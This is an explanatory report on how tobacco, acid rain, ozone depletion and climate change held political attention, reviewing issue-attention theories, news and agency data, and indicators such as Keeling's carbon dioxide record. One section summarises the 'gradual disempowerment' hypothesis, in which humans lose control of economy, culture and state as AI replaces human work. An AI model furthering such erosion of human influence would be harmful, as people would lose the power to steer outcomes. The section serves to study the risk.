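# How slow-moving problems won lasting political attention, and whether gradual AI disempowerment could

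## What is a slow-moving problem, and how is political attention to it measured?

A slow-moving problem is a harm that builds up over years or decades, with no clear starting point. Smoking is one example, since lung cancer usually appears decades after the first cigarette. Another is acid rain, in which sulphur and nitrogen pollution from power stations and vehicles drifted across borders and gradually acidified lakes and soils. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in spray cans and refrigerators, thinned the ozone layer, which screens out much of the sun's ultraviolet light. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels is warming the climate. These four problems are unusual in having held political attention for decades. Most problems get public attention only briefly, and many slow harms never got much.

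A carrier is anything that keeps bringing a problem back to the attention of the public or government. The carriers of the four older problems are relevant again because some researchers expect a new slow-moving problem called gradual disempowerment, in which people would lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step as artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human participation.

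### Why slow harms get little attention

Delay is part of the reason, because a government that cuts pollution now bears the cost during its own term, while most of the benefit arrives under its successors. The victims are also scattered. One smoker's lung cancer looks like a private misfortune, and the pattern is visible only in statistics on thousands of patients. News reporting also depends on the day's events, and a gas concentration slightly higher than last year's gives an editor very little to print.

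In *The Politics of Attention*, Jones and Baumgartner (2005) studied how the US federal government handles the evidence it receives, and concluded that officials have too much of it. Agencies, interest groups, think tanks and academics all send them reports. To set priorities, officials must put off whatever can wait, and a slow-moving problem can nearly always wait another year. Jones and Baumgartner found no fixed relation between the severity of a problem and the size of the official response. Decision-makers often ignore important changes until they become severe or someone with a stake in them points them out. The same warning may lead to action in a quiet year and to nothing in a crowded one. If that is right, strong evidence of a slow harm does not guarantee that officials will pay attention to it.

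### Agendas and their limits

An agenda is the set of problems that the public, the media or a government is attending to at a given time. Political scientists usually distinguish several agendas. The public agenda is the set of issues citizens care about most. The governmental agenda is the set of issues under discussion in legislatures and ministries, and the decision agenda is the much shorter list of issues that officials are about to decide. If a parliament holds hearings on climate change for ten years but no climate bill comes close to a vote, climate change is on the governmental agenda but not the decision agenda. Problems can be higher or lower on each agenda, so it makes more sense to ask how high a problem is than whether it is on the agenda at all.

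In *The Rise and Fall of Social Problems*, Hilgartner and Bosk (1988) describe public attention as a scarce resource. Each public arena, such as a newspaper or a legislature, has a limited "carrying capacity", set by constraints such as the number of columns in a newspaper or the number of days a committee sits. People promoting different problems compete for this space, and a problem needs sustained drama to stay there, which slow harms rarely provide.

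The result is a hierarchy of problems, which Geels and Penna (2015) summarise from the same work. A few problems reach "celebrity status". A larger group below them has some public attention, which professionals, activists and interest groups work to maintain. Most problems stay on the margins. The middle group is the more realistic aim for a slow-moving problem, because nothing about such a problem makes celebrity status likely to last.

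### How researchers measure attention

Issue attention is the share of limited attention that one problem gets. Researchers have no single measure of it and mostly rely on surveys, news counts and legislative records, each of which covers a different agenda.

The usual survey measure comes from the polling company Gallup, which has for decades asked Americans to name the most important problem facing the country. Researchers use the percentage who name a problem to measure its place on the public agenda. Because people name only one or two problems, a rise for one tends to push others down, which fits the idea that attention is scarce. A known weakness of the question is that it mixes how important an issue is with how badly things are going. Voters may care about the economy just as much in a boom as in a slump, but they name it as a problem far more often in a slump.

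It is also a severe test. Ansolabehere and Konisky, writing in *Boston Review*, described a decade of surveys in which large majorities of Americans expressed concern about climate change, but few named it among the most important problems. These findings are compatible because asking people whether they worry at all measures concern, while asking what they would put first measures issue attention. Confusing the two makes a slow-moving problem look far more secure or far more neglected than it is.

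Researchers measure the media agenda by counting the articles on a problem and dividing by all the articles printed, so that a thicker newspaper does not look like greater interest. They measure the governmental agenda by counting legislative hearings, though a committee can hold hearings with no intention of passing a law. The Policy Agendas Project, a large US database, sorts hearings, budgets and Gallup poll answers into the same topic categories so that researchers can compare them.

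In the late 1960s, at a time of riots in many American cities, press coverage of crime, the share of Americans calling it the most important problem, and congressional hearings on it all rose together, according to Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*. Congress passed a major crime act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The three measures of attention diverged after 1968. Baumgartner and colleagues could not tell which one had led, because the press, the public and Congress were reacting to one another. Nearly all research on attention has this difficulty, and a rise in news coverage before a law does not prove that the coverage produced the law.

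Social media posts offer a newer measure of attention. *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption* (Signé, 2026) describes a study by Schiff (2024) that tested whether online attention to AI influences what the US Congress focuses on. Schiff found an influence when the public was discussing the economics of AI but none when it was discussing the ethics, even though policymakers' own interest in AI ethics was growing.

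### Three theories of rising and falling attention

The best-known account is the economist Anthony Downs's *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), which argues that most American domestic problems pass through a five-stage "issue-attention cycle". They suddenly become prominent, then fade from public attention while still largely unsolved.

1. In the pre-problem stage conditions are already bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public is not.
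2. Alarmed discovery follows, often after dramatic events such as the US riots of 1965 to 1967, along with euphoric confidence that society can fix the problem quickly.
3. People then realise the cost. A remedy needs money and also sacrifice, because part of the problem comes from arrangements that benefit millions. Cars cause smog and congestion, and their owners like driving them.
4. Interest declines. Some people become discouraged, others feel threatened and avoid the subject, others are bored, and by now a fresher problem is usually entering its own second stage.
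5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a long twilight with occasional revivals.

Downs thought that only some problems went this way, and that these generally have three features to some degree. A minority, usually less than 15 per cent of the population, suffers from the problem much more than the majority does. The suffering arises from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem has no intrinsically exciting qualities, or no longer does.

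The last two conditions describe slow-moving problems very well. The first fits tobacco better than ozone depletion or climate change, which affect everybody, although few people at any one time can point to a loss of their own. The timing is a worse mismatch. In the cases Downs had in mind, such as poverty and malnutrition, conditions were usually at their worst before the public noticed. A harm that accumulates can keep growing through all five stages, so a loss of interest does more damage.

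In the fifth stage, agencies and programmes founded during the period of alarm tend to remain. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which was created for the "War on Poverty" of the 1960s and still ran programmes after poverty had faded as a public issue. He expected problems that had been through the cycle to get more attention on average than undiscovered ones. Downs wrote from observation and had not measured attention over time, but *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) later found a broadly similar pattern in the founding and reorganisation of US federal agencies.

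Baumgartner and Jones offered a different theory, punctuated equilibrium, in 1993. They found that policy stays stable for long periods and then changes in bursts. In their explanation, a legislature or a president can attend to only a few high-profile matters at a time, so government hands the rest to small communities of officials, specialists and interest groups, which work on thousands of issues in parallel. They call a community dominated by one interest a policy monopoly. It depends on a favourable public image of the policy and dampens pressure for change.

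Policy changes when the image breaks down. For years, Americans associated civilian nuclear power with progress and technical expertise. Then opponents linked it to danger and environmental damage, politicians and agencies from outside the established group became involved, and the monopoly began to collapse. In such periods, each action prompts others, and a modest change in circumstances can produce a large change in policy. Baumgartner and colleagues compare the process to dropping grains of sand steadily onto a pile, which causes many small slides and occasionally a huge one.

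They also tested the idea on yearly changes in sixty categories of US federal spending from 1947 to 2003. If spending adjusted smoothly, the changes would roughly follow a bell curve. The actual figures contained far more tiny changes than a bell curve would, fewer moderate ones, and more very large ones. This fits the theory well, although the distribution alone cannot show that shifts in attention caused the large changes. The theory offers some hope for slow-moving problems, because institutions set up during a burst of attention often remain afterwards, and specialists inside them keep working on the issue. Low public attention is therefore normal for a policy area and doesn't prove that governments have abandoned it.

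John Kingdon, a political scientist, was more concerned with timing. In his 1984 account, three largely independent streams run through government. The problem stream consists of conditions that people have come to see as needing action. In the policy stream, specialists develop solutions, which survive if they are technically feasible, affordable and consistent with prevailing values. The politics stream consists of the national mood, the strength of organised interests, and changes of government. When the three streams come together, a "policy window" opens briefly, and advocates whom Kingdon called "policy entrepreneurs" try to push a proposal through it. A problem without a plausible solution seldom reaches the decision agenda, however worried people are.

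According to Kingdon, officials learn of problems in three main ways. Indicators are regular measurements, such as disease rates or the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air. Focusing events are sudden, rare events, such as hurricanes or industrial accidents, that reveal harm and draw public and official attention at the same time. Feedback is news about how existing policies are working, mostly complaints.

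A focusing event does not always open a window. Signé cites Thomas Birkland's 1998 finding that the effect depends on existing public interest, how clear the causes and harms are, and whether organised groups are ready to use the event. Signé also reviews Cairney and Zahariadis's attempt to make Kingdon's framework testable. They expected sudden changes in indicators to move a problem up the agenda, but the indicators of a slow-moving problem hardly ever change suddenly.

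Kingdon's framework is easier to apply to a single story than to test across many, and it mainly covers how issues gain attention. Its one useful point about persistence is that some policy windows open on a schedule, with elections, annual budgets and laws that expire unless legislators renew them. Advocates can prepare for those without waiting for a disaster.

### Six possible carriers

None of the three theories leads one to expect decades of intense public attention to anything. If the four older problems lasted, something must have revived them repeatedly or kept officials at work in between. There are six main candidates:

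- measured numbers, above all a headline indicator, meaning one regularly published number that stands for the size of a problem;
- repeated scientific assessments, official reviews in which experts judge the whole evidence for policymakers;
- shocks and symbols, meaning focusing events and the images or phrases that outlive them;
- permanent campaign organisations, whose staff press the issue in quiet years as well as busy ones;
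- expert networks, or epistemic communities, whose recognised members share beliefs about causes and remedies and advise governments;
- scheduled meetings, usually under a treaty, which bring governments back to the problem on a fixed date.

The main dates give an idea of how long these carriers had to work.

| Tobacco | Acid rain | Ozone depletion | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950: British and American studies link smoking to lung cancer | 1967: Swedish scientist Svante Odén warns of acid rain in a newspaper | 1974: Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warn that CFCs could destroy ozone | 1958: Charles Keeling begins measuring carbon dioxide at Mauna Loa, Hawaii |
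| 1964: first US Surgeon General's report on smoking | 1972: Sweden raises the problem at the UN environment conference in Stockholm | 1978: United States bans CFCs in most spray cans | 1988: governments set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change |
| 1971: US ban on radio and television cigarette advertising takes effect | 1979: European and North American states sign an air pollution convention | 1985: British scientists report the Antarctic ozone hole | 1990: the panel's first assessment |
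| 1986: Surgeon General's report on second-hand smoke | 1985: Helsinki Protocol requires sulphur cuts of 30 per cent | 1987: Montreal Protocol limits CFCs | 1992: UN climate convention |
| 1998: cigarette makers settle with 46 US states | 1990: US law creates trading in sulphur permits | 1990: London amendment sets a date for ending CFC production | 1997: Kyoto Protocol sets binding targets for richer countries |
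| 2003: World Health Organization adopts a tobacco treaty | 1994: Oslo Protocol bases sulphur cuts on critical loads, the most pollution an ecosystem can receive without known long-term damage | 2016: Kigali amendment adds gases that replaced CFCs | 2015: Paris Agreement |

A treaty limiting CFCs came 13 years after the first published warning about them, while the first international treaty on tobacco came 53 years after the 1950 studies.

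### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual AI disempowerment has no such record yet. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) defines disempowerment as humans being unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. The paper concentrates on the economy, culture and states. People steer these systems partly by deliberate acts such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people have more influence because the systems have always needed human labour and thought to function, and that this influence is easy to overlook because it has never been absent. Firms pay workers, who then have money to spend on what they want. Ideas have needed people to hold them, so the most destructive ones tended to die out along with the communities that held them. Governments have needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials, which gave them a reason to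 educate people and extend their rights. States that live on oil revenue depend less on taxing their citizens, and already tend to be less responsive to them.

If AI does the work instead, this second kind of influence weakens. The deliberate kind weakens too, since a strike puts little pressure on an employer that can replace the strikers with machines. Companies adopt AI because competitors do, states because rivals do, and individuals because it is useful or good company; those who don't adopt it fall behind. This can happen without a sudden takeover or a plot by AI systems, and every system may do exactly what its user asked. Losses of influence in one area can then spread to others, for example when firms that have replaced their workers use the profits to influence law and public opinion. The hypothesis is contested. In its strongest form, people permanently lose the ability to secure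 basic necessities. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a milder version, relative disempowerment, in which people keep their wealth or even grow richer while their share of economic and political influence shrinks. Economic growth would be strong throughout, so the people losing influence might not notice.

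## Do long-running problems go through a cycle of alarm and neglect?

In both Downs's issue-attention cycle and punctuated equilibrium, excitement about a problem is brief. Downs expected a long period of reduced attention to follow, while Baumgartner and Jones expected a new policy that holds until the next burst of attention. A rise and fall in attention over five years fits either theory, so only records covering decades can distinguish them. Researchers have built such records from the founding of government agencies, governments' annual speeches and newspaper archives.

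### What a burst of attention leaves in government

Peters and Hogwood used the official directory of US federal bodies to count 2,071 changes between March 1933 and July 1982. Each change was the founding of an organisation, its abolition, or its replacement by one or more successors. They preferred this measure to spending, since a budget can grow because more people qualify for a benefit, whereas somebody has to decide to create or replace an agency.

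Nearly every policy area had a clear peak decade. Agriculture and commerce peaked in the 1930s, defence in the 1940s, welfare and transport in the 1960s, and health, energy and justice in the 1970s. Changes in environmental policy were the most concentrated, with none recorded before 1960 and two-thirds of the 33 in the 1970s.

That much looks like Downs's cycle, but activity did not fall back to its earlier level. In the five policy areas that Peters and Hogwood compared, it averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak decade than before. Much of the later activity involved fixing agencies that the government had set up in a hurry. In commerce, replacements made up 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. The government also generally founded new agencies more often after the peak than before it.

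Advocates have advantages in a second debate about a problem that they lacked in the first. The government has already accepted some responsibility for the problem, and an agency exists whose staff want to keep their jobs and their say over how the service runs. The agency's clients also have benefits to lose, and often a right to be consulted.

The 66 per cent figure should be treated with caution because the first "decade" in the data lasts only seven years and the last twelve and a half, which tends to inflate the later totals. The yearly rate of changes to welfare bodies still roughly doubled after the 1960s, but the rate for transport bodies fell from about 2.2 to 1.8. Defence activity rose, but the Cold War is enough to explain that. The environment peaked too late for any comparison, and Peters and Hogwood found that abolitions of environmental bodies became more common after the first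 wave of these bodies was founded. A peak clearly can leave lasting institutions, but the evidence that it usually does is weaker than the average suggests.

They also compared the agency record with 79 Gallup polls on the most important problem facing the country. In seven of twelve policy areas, agency activity peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four, including the environment, it peaked in the following decade. Government was often still reorganising to deal with a problem after public concern had peaked.

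European evidence is harder to interpret, because attention can move from one level of government to another. Breeman and Timmermans (2017), in *Dynamics in Attention to Environmental Problems*, coded sentence by sentence the annual speeches in which the Danish, Dutch, British and Spanish governments announced their plans, from roughly 1980 to 2010. They did the same for the conclusions of the European Council, the regular summit of EU heads of government. Danish attention to the environment peaked in 1981, 1988 and 1995, ebbing after each peak, and Dutch attention came in waves, each lower than the last. Taken alone, those two series support Downs. But the European Council's attention peaked around 1990 and 2002, and in the years after 2002 it averaged more than that of any of the four national governments. As the EU took over more environmental law, Danish and Dutch ministers had less reason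 to raise the subject at home.

British and Spanish attention rose along with the EU's, so this is not a general rule. The Dutch result was statistically significant only after 1991. Other researchers have found that the Danish parliament kept discussing the environment even as the government mentioned it less in its speeches. Still, the peaks in attention had lasting effects. In 1989 the Dutch government announced its first national environmental plan, and it published a new one every four years until 2001. The Spanish government called for an environment ministry in its 1996 speech. Breeman and Timmermans think Downs may have understated the importance of such institutions.

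Evidence from Canada gives little support to either theory. Howlett tested both against attention to nuclear energy and acid rain there from 1977 to 1992. Stuart Soroka objected to the test's data, statistics and reading of the theories, and Howlett (1999) is a reply to him. Two issues over sixteen years are weak grounds for rejecting claims about decades, but the result is still a reason for caution in applying the theories outside the United States, since both grew out of American experience. Punctuated equilibrium depends partly on congressional committees being free to take up a neglected problem, and parliamentary systems may offer fewer such opportunities.

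### Climate change in the news

Newspapers provide a month-by-month record that is more detailed than the one agencies provide. In *Media Attention for Climate Change around the World*, Schäfer, Ivanova and Schmidt (2012) searched 37 leading newspapers in 27 countries from 1996 to 2010 and found 153,261 articles that mentioned climate change. Such articles became far more common after 2005.

| Share of all articles | 1997–2000 | 2001–2005 | 2006–2009 |
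|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all countries | 0.20% | 0.29% | 1.26% |
| Australia | 0.34% | 0.52% | 3.61% |
| Indonesia | 0.17% | 0.30% | 2.76% |
| United States | 0.31% | 0.42% | 1.37% |
| Germany | 0.14% | 0.23% | 0.90% |
| India | 0.20% | 0.12% | 0.58% |

Few single subjects get as much as 1.26 per cent of coverage. Stem cell research, which some critics thought the media had hyped, made up 0.12 per cent of coverage in one leading German newspaper between 1997 and 2003. Six of the 27 countries have no figure for the first period, and the average increase is slightly larger without them.

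Coverage of climate change rose in most countries in late 2006 and early 2007 and stayed at a higher level until the end of 2009, with short peaks above that level, many of them during UN climate conferences. In a simple cycle, coverage would have fallen back to about its old level after each peak. Schäfer and colleagues call the sustained rise a clear shift in attention levels. They link it partly to climate change spreading into other areas of policy, such as economics, which gave reporters on more than one beat reason to mention it.

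The pattern a study finds depends heavily on how many years it covers. Schäfer and colleagues review an earlier study of two American newspapers from 1980 to 1995, in which climate coverage jumped in 1988, peaked in 1989 and declined until 1994, much as Downs would have predicted. But a study of the *New York Times* from 1969 to 2005 found the highest attention in the 2000s, so the 1989 peak was part of a longer rise and the decline that followed was temporary. Coverage in British newspapers also fell between 1991 and 1996 and then recovered.

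The 27-country series has the same weakness. It ends in mid-2010, a few months after the Copenhagen climate conference, and growth had already stopped by then. Three or four high years are too few to show that a new level will last.

### The fall since 2021

Later figures come from the Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado Boulder, whose global newspaper series starts in 2004. Coverage peaked in 2021, well after Copenhagen, and had fallen 38 per cent by early 2026, according to Grist's *The Planet Is Overheating, But You Might Not Know It*. The decline steepened near the end of that period. Coverage fell 14 per cent from 2024 to 2025, the third warmest year on record, according to CU Boulder Today's *Climate change media coverage fell 14% in 2025*.

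Coverage fell even more steeply the following spring. In April 2026 it was 33 per cent below April 2025, and 43 per cent lower in North America, according to MeCCO's *The electrostates of the future v the petrostates of the past* (2026). The cumulative gap between the two years then narrowed, from 35 per cent over the first five months (MeCCO, *We live in troubled times*, 2026) to just under 28 per cent by the end of July (MeCCO, *Uncharted territory*, 2026) and 25 per cent by the end of August (MeCCO, *Windfall war profits*, 2026). In August alone, when Europe had heatwaves and drought, coverage was only 2 per cent below its August 2025 level, though 2025 was already a poor year.

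German outlets show a longer decline. They gave climate change an average of 2.3 per cent of their coverage in 2019, the highest on record, and 0.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to *German media*, from the University of Hamburg's Climate Matters project. The 2026 shares ranged from 1.7 per cent at the public broadcaster's news site, tagesschau.de, to 0.2 per cent at the tabloid site bild.de. The 2026 average is about the same as the 0.90 per cent that Schäfer and colleagues found in two German newspapers for 2006 to 2009. The outlets and search methods differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that German coverage has lost the gains of the late 2010s without returning to the 0.14 per cent of the late 1990s.

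Some of the suggested causes fit Downs's cycle. Max Boykoff, who leads MeCCO, told CU Boulder Today that editors may sense their readers are tired of the subject, and that a stream of news from the Trump administration competes for limited space. He also pointed to newsroom cuts, which are not part of Downs's stages. Grist reports that the *Washington Post* dismissed most of its climate team in early 2026, and that the broadcaster CBS laid off most of its own a few months before. Specialist reporters play roughly the same role at a newspaper as an agency does in a government, and coverage may be slower to revive without them.

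Public concern about global warming has held up better than media coverage of it. In surveys by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, the share of Americans who said they heard about global warming in the media at least once a week fell from 35 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in December 2025. The number who worry about it hardly changed, but it ranked 24th of 25 issues for voters because other issues had overtaken it. *La planète brûle. Les médias regardent ailleurs* (Puel, 2026) also describes worry as rising while coverage falls. These findings suggest that global warming lost attention more because other issues competed for it than because people became bored or discouraged.

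### What keyword counts can and cannot measure

All these figures come from keyword searches of archives. Schäfer and colleagues searched for "climate" within a few words of terms such as "change", "warming" or "disaster", along with phrases like "greenhouse effect", and had native speakers check the searches in several languages. They then removed duplicates and irrelevant articles. The method seems reliable on timing, because coverage in the two newspapers they studied in each of three countries rose and fell almost together, with correlations of 0.96 in Australia, 0.95 in Germany and 0.83 in India.

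The article count is weaker as a measure of how seriously the press takes a problem. An article with one passing mention, or a hostile one, counts as much as an investigation. For example, one of the few climate segments CBS broadcast after its layoffs was about polar bears thriving despite melting ice. The count also depends on vocabulary. Many Democrats in Congress have stopped using the phrase "climate change", so the search may now miss a report on their energy policies.

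MeCCO's figures are also limited because they count climate stories rather than measure their share of all coverage. If a newspaper cuts staff and prints fewer stories overall, its count of climate stories can fall even if their share stays the same. This probably explains some of the fall since 2021, but the German figures, which are shares, show that it can't explain all of it.

### What exists by the time attention fades

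A decline in coverage does most harm when it comes before any laws or programmes to address the problem are in place. American climate politics in the early 1990s came close to this. Press interest fell for five years after 1989, and by the end of that period the country still had no federal limit on greenhouse gases. It had joined the 1992 UN climate convention, but the convention set it no binding target. This outcome fits Downs's cycle best, although even he expected some agencies and programmes to survive.

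Acid rain, by contrast, stayed on the US government's agenda for over a decade while officials treated it as a priority but adopted no solution. *Acid Rain and the Key Factors of Issue Maintenance* (1994) calls this the issue maintenance stage. In 1990, Congress passed a law that limited the total number of sulphur permits and required power stations to hold one for every ton they emitted. Acid rain then faded from the news, but emissions kept falling because the permit system ran every year without needing continued public alarm. American power stations now release over 90 per cent less sulphur dioxide than in 1990, partly because cheap natural gas displaced coal and later rules tightened the limits. This sequence of a long stalemate, a sudden change and then routine work by specialists fits punctuated equilibrium well.

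Climate coverage has so far followed neither path. Its step up in 2006 and 2007 resembles a punctuation, but no agency or law keeps newspaper coverage at the new level. A sixfold rise is also more than Downs's cycle would suggest. The German figures are consistent with a lasting gain, though a much smaller one than the 2019 coverage implied.

Rules offer protection, but they can be repealed. President Biden signed the first comprehensive US climate law in 2022, a year after global news coverage of climate change peaked. The law relied on incentives for clean technology. Congress has since repealed most of it under President Trump, with coverage well below its peak.

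## What did measured numbers do for harms nobody could see?

A monitoring station keeps taking readings even when newspapers drop a subject for years, so a regularly published number could plausibly keep attention on a slow-moving problem. Each of the four older problems had at least one such number. The scientists who collected them rarely set out to influence politics. One record nearly ended several times for lack of money, and another sat unread on sheets of paper.

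### Carbon dioxide

In the early 1950s nobody could measure carbon dioxide in the open air well enough to detect a gradual rise. After a conference in Stockholm in 1954, researchers set up 15 measuring stations across Scandinavia, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024). The readings varied too much to be useful for studying the climate, because a nearby factory, forest or flock of sheep could change the level.

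Charles Keeling, then a young researcher in California, built a more precise instrument for measuring carbon dioxide from a design in a 1916 paper and took it into the wilderness. He kept getting the same figure in the cleanest places, which showed that the atmosphere had a background level scientists could track. The International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957 and 1958, then paid for instruments that recorded the gas continuously. Keeling put one in Antarctica and another on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano surrounded by thousands of miles of ocean.

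The first Mauna Loa reading, on 29 March 1958, was 313 parts per million (ppm), or 313 molecules of carbon dioxide per million molecules of dry air. The level rises and falls each year, peaking in May before northern plants start to absorb the gas. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reports a peak of 432.0 ppm in May 2026. Before the Industrial Revolution, the level was about 280 ppm.

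The method is simple. *Trends in Atmospheric Carbon Dioxide (CO2)* (2026), from the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), explains that each monthly figure is an average of daily averages, which use only the hours when clean background air is passing the station. NOAA has taken its own measurements alongside Keeling's since 1974. Its figure for May 2026 was 432.3 ppm, which differs from the figure in Keeling's record by less than 0.1 per cent.

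Keeling's record settled whether the oceans and plants would absorb the extra carbon dioxide from burning fuel. By 1960 he could report that the level in the air was rising, at about the rate expected if the oceans were not absorbing all of the extra gas.

### Ozone

Scientists measure the ozone layer in Dobson units (DU). A reading of 100 DU means that all the ozone overhead, compressed to sea-level pressure, would form a layer one millimetre thick. The average is about 300 DU, according to the British Antarctic Survey (2022), which defines an ozone hole as an area below 220 DU. The standard ground instrument measures ozone by comparing two wavelengths of ultraviolet sunlight, one of which ozone absorbs much more strongly.

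The Survey had taken these readings at Halley Bay in Antarctica since the 1950s, but staff recorded them on paper and a large backlog built up. *The story behind the discovery of the ozone hole*, published by UKRI, the British government's research funding body, describes how a young physicist, Jonathan Shanklin, began to work through it. For an open day, he compared a recent year's readings with older ones, expecting to reassure visitors that spray cans and Concorde were harmless, but the two sets did not match. Average October ozone over Halley fell from about 300 DU in 1975 to below 200 DU by 1984.

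Farman, Gardiner and Shanklin published the series in May 1985 in *Large losses of total ozone in Antarctica reveal seasonal ClOx/NOx interaction*. The computer models of the time, which simulated air at 30 degrees north, predicted only small changes for at least another decade. Farman and colleagues suggested that extreme cold made the Antarctic ozone layer unusually sensitive to chlorine. They also plotted CFC concentrations upside down on the same graph as ozone, so readers could see that ozone fell as CFCs rose.

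A NASA satellite had been measuring Antarctic ozone since 1978. *The discovery of the Antarctic Ozone Hole* (Bhartia and McPeters, 2018) gives NASA's own account, which differs from a popular version of the story in which the satellite's software threw away the low readings and NASA noticed them only after the British paper came out.

The software matched the satellite's measurements to 21 standard ozone profiles, with totals between 200 and 650 DU. It flagged readings far outside that range because it could not process them reliably. Computers were slow, so the readings for October 1983 were not processed until June 1984. The team noticed the flagged readings within hours. They ruled out a fault in the satellite and checked its readings against those from the ground station at the South Pole, which were normal and about twice as high as the satellite's. The ground readings were wrong, probably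 because of operator error. The Halley readings could have shown which set was right, but nobody had sent them to the world ozone archive.

Correct South Pole readings arrived in October 1984. The NASA team submitted a conference abstract that December and showed its first map in August 1985, three months after the British paper. Shanklin had written to NASA in October 1983 to ask whether satellites could confirm his low values, but the letter went to a different NASA centre, and no record shows that it reached the satellite team. Gavin Schmidt (2017), in *What did NASA know? and when did they know it?*, blames poor communication between isolated groups more than overconfidence in software. That seems right, because several groups had the evidence but no routine for comparing it.

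### Acid rain

Rain and lakes gave researchers two ways of measuring acid rain. One was acidity itself, on the pH scale, where pure water is 7 and lower values are more acidic. The scale is logarithmic:

pH = −log₁₀[H⁺]

Here [H⁺] is the concentration of hydrogen ions in moles per litre, so a fall of one pH unit means ten times the concentration. Rain in clean air has a pH of about 5.6, because carbon dioxide dissolves in it, though natural acids can lower it further. At Hubbard Brook, a research forest in New Hampshire where ecologists began sampling rain in 1963, the average in the late 1960s was about 4.1. The difference of 1.5 units means that rain was roughly 32 times as acidic (10^1.5 ≈ 32), though a fall from 5.6 to 4.1 doesn't sound like much to most people.

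Lake pH was easier to interpret, because most fish eggs fail to hatch at about pH 5. But a lake's acidity also depends on its surroundings. Limestone, unlike granite, neutralises acid, and some peaty lakes are acidic without any pollution. In the 1970s the Norwegian geologist Ivan Rosenqvist argued that changes in land use explained much of the damage, and nobody could refute him with a low reading from one lake.

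The second measure was sulphur deposition, the weight of sulphur that lands on each hectare in a year. A European monitoring programme has tracked it since the late 1970s, building on an earlier study by the OECD, a group of richer economies. Stations measure sulphur in the air and rain. Modellers combine each country's emissions with weather records to calculate where its sulphur lands, and check the results against the stations' measurements.

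These calculations attributed most of the sulphur falling on Norway and Sweden to other countries. This was more useful to diplomats than pH because it linked damage in one country to chimneys in another, and governments could promise to cut their emissions. The Helsinki Protocol's 30 per cent cut was a round number that was not based on any measurement of what lakes could tolerate, which critical loads later provided.

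### Smoking

Statisticians calculate cigarettes per adult by dividing total consumption by the adult population. In the United States the figure rose from 54 a year in 1900 to 4,345 in 1963, then fell to about 2,260 by 1998. It can fall because fewer adults smoke or because smokers cut down. Smoking prevalence, the share of adults who smoke, measures only the first change. In the US National Health Interview Survey, prevalence was 42.4 per cent in 1965 and 11.6 per cent in 2022.

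The third number is deaths attributed to smoking, which nobody can count directly. A doctor usually can't tell whether a particular smoker would have developed lung cancer anyway. Epidemiologists instead estimate the attributable fraction, the share of deaths from a disease that would not have happened if nobody had smoked:

AF = p(RR − 1) / [1 + p(RR − 1)]

In this formula, p is the share of people who smoke, and RR, the relative risk, is the death rate from the disease among smokers divided by the rate among non-smokers.

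Suppose that 40 per cent of a population of 100,000 smoke, and that each year lung cancer kills 10 in every 100,000 non-smokers and 100 in every 100,000 smokers. The relative risk is 10. Each year, 6 of the 60,000 non-smokers and 40 of the 40,000 smokers die of lung cancer, 46 in all. If nobody had smoked, there would have been 10 deaths. Smoking therefore accounts for 36 of the 46 deaths, or 78 per cent. The formula gives the same answer, since 0.4 × 9 = 3.6 and 3.6 / 4.6 = 0.78.

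Researchers get a national total by repeating this for each disease and adding up the deaths. The US Surgeon General's 2014 report put the total at about 480,000 deaths a year, including those from second-hand smoke. A single total lets people see many separate illnesses as one public problem.

The estimate has weaknesses. Researchers have to adjust for other differences between smokers and non-smokers, such as how much they drink. Timing is harder to deal with, because deaths this year reflect smoking decades ago. Using today's prevalence therefore gives too low an estimate in a country where many people have quit. American men's lung cancer death rate peaked around 1990, nearly thirty years after cigarette consumption per adult peaked. A government that judged its tobacco policy by deaths alone would have seen no benefit for decades.

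### What the useful numbers had in common

Four properties of a number seem to have mattered: regular publication by a trusted source, a clear trend, a link to a cause, and a threshold or target. None of the seven numbers had all four from the start.

| Number | Regular and trusted? | Clear direction? | Linked to a cause? | Threshold or target? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide | Yes, with two parallel records since 1974 | Yes, up every year | Yes, mainly fossil fuels | No agreed safe level |
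| Antarctic ozone | Not before 1985 | Steep fall, then a slow and uneven recovery | In dispute until 1987–88 | 220 DU marks a hole |
| pH of rain and lakes | Yes, once networks existed | Varied from lake to lake | Weak for any single lake | About pH 5 for fish eggs |
| Sulphur deposition | Yes, since the late 1970s | Yes, down after the 1980s | Yes, traced to countries | Emission cuts, later critical loads |
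| Cigarettes per adult | Yes | Yes, up and then down | It measures the cause | No widely used one |
| Smoking prevalence | Yes, since 1965 in the US | Yes, down | It measures the cause | Yes, national targets |
| Deaths from smoking | Occasional estimates | Slow to respond | Yes, by construction | No widely used one |

Smoking prevalence was the most useful of these numbers, partly because governments could set a target for it. In 1980 US health officials aimed to get adult smoking below 25 per cent by 1990. The rate that year was 25.5 per cent, so anyone could see that they had narrowly missed the target.

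Carbon dioxide is the best measured of the seven but has the weakest target. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that there is no agreement on a safe concentration. Ambitious plans aimed to stabilise it between 400 and 500 ppm, while some campaigners wanted it below 350. Governments instead adopted temperature limits of 1.5 and 2 degrees, and turning these into a limit on emissions takes further calculation.

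Ozone readings have a threshold, but their trend is noisy. NOAA (2026) reported in November that unusual weather made the 2026 ozone hole the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring, although the ozone layer is still recovering. Someone who looked only at that year's figure would conclude that the treaty was failing.

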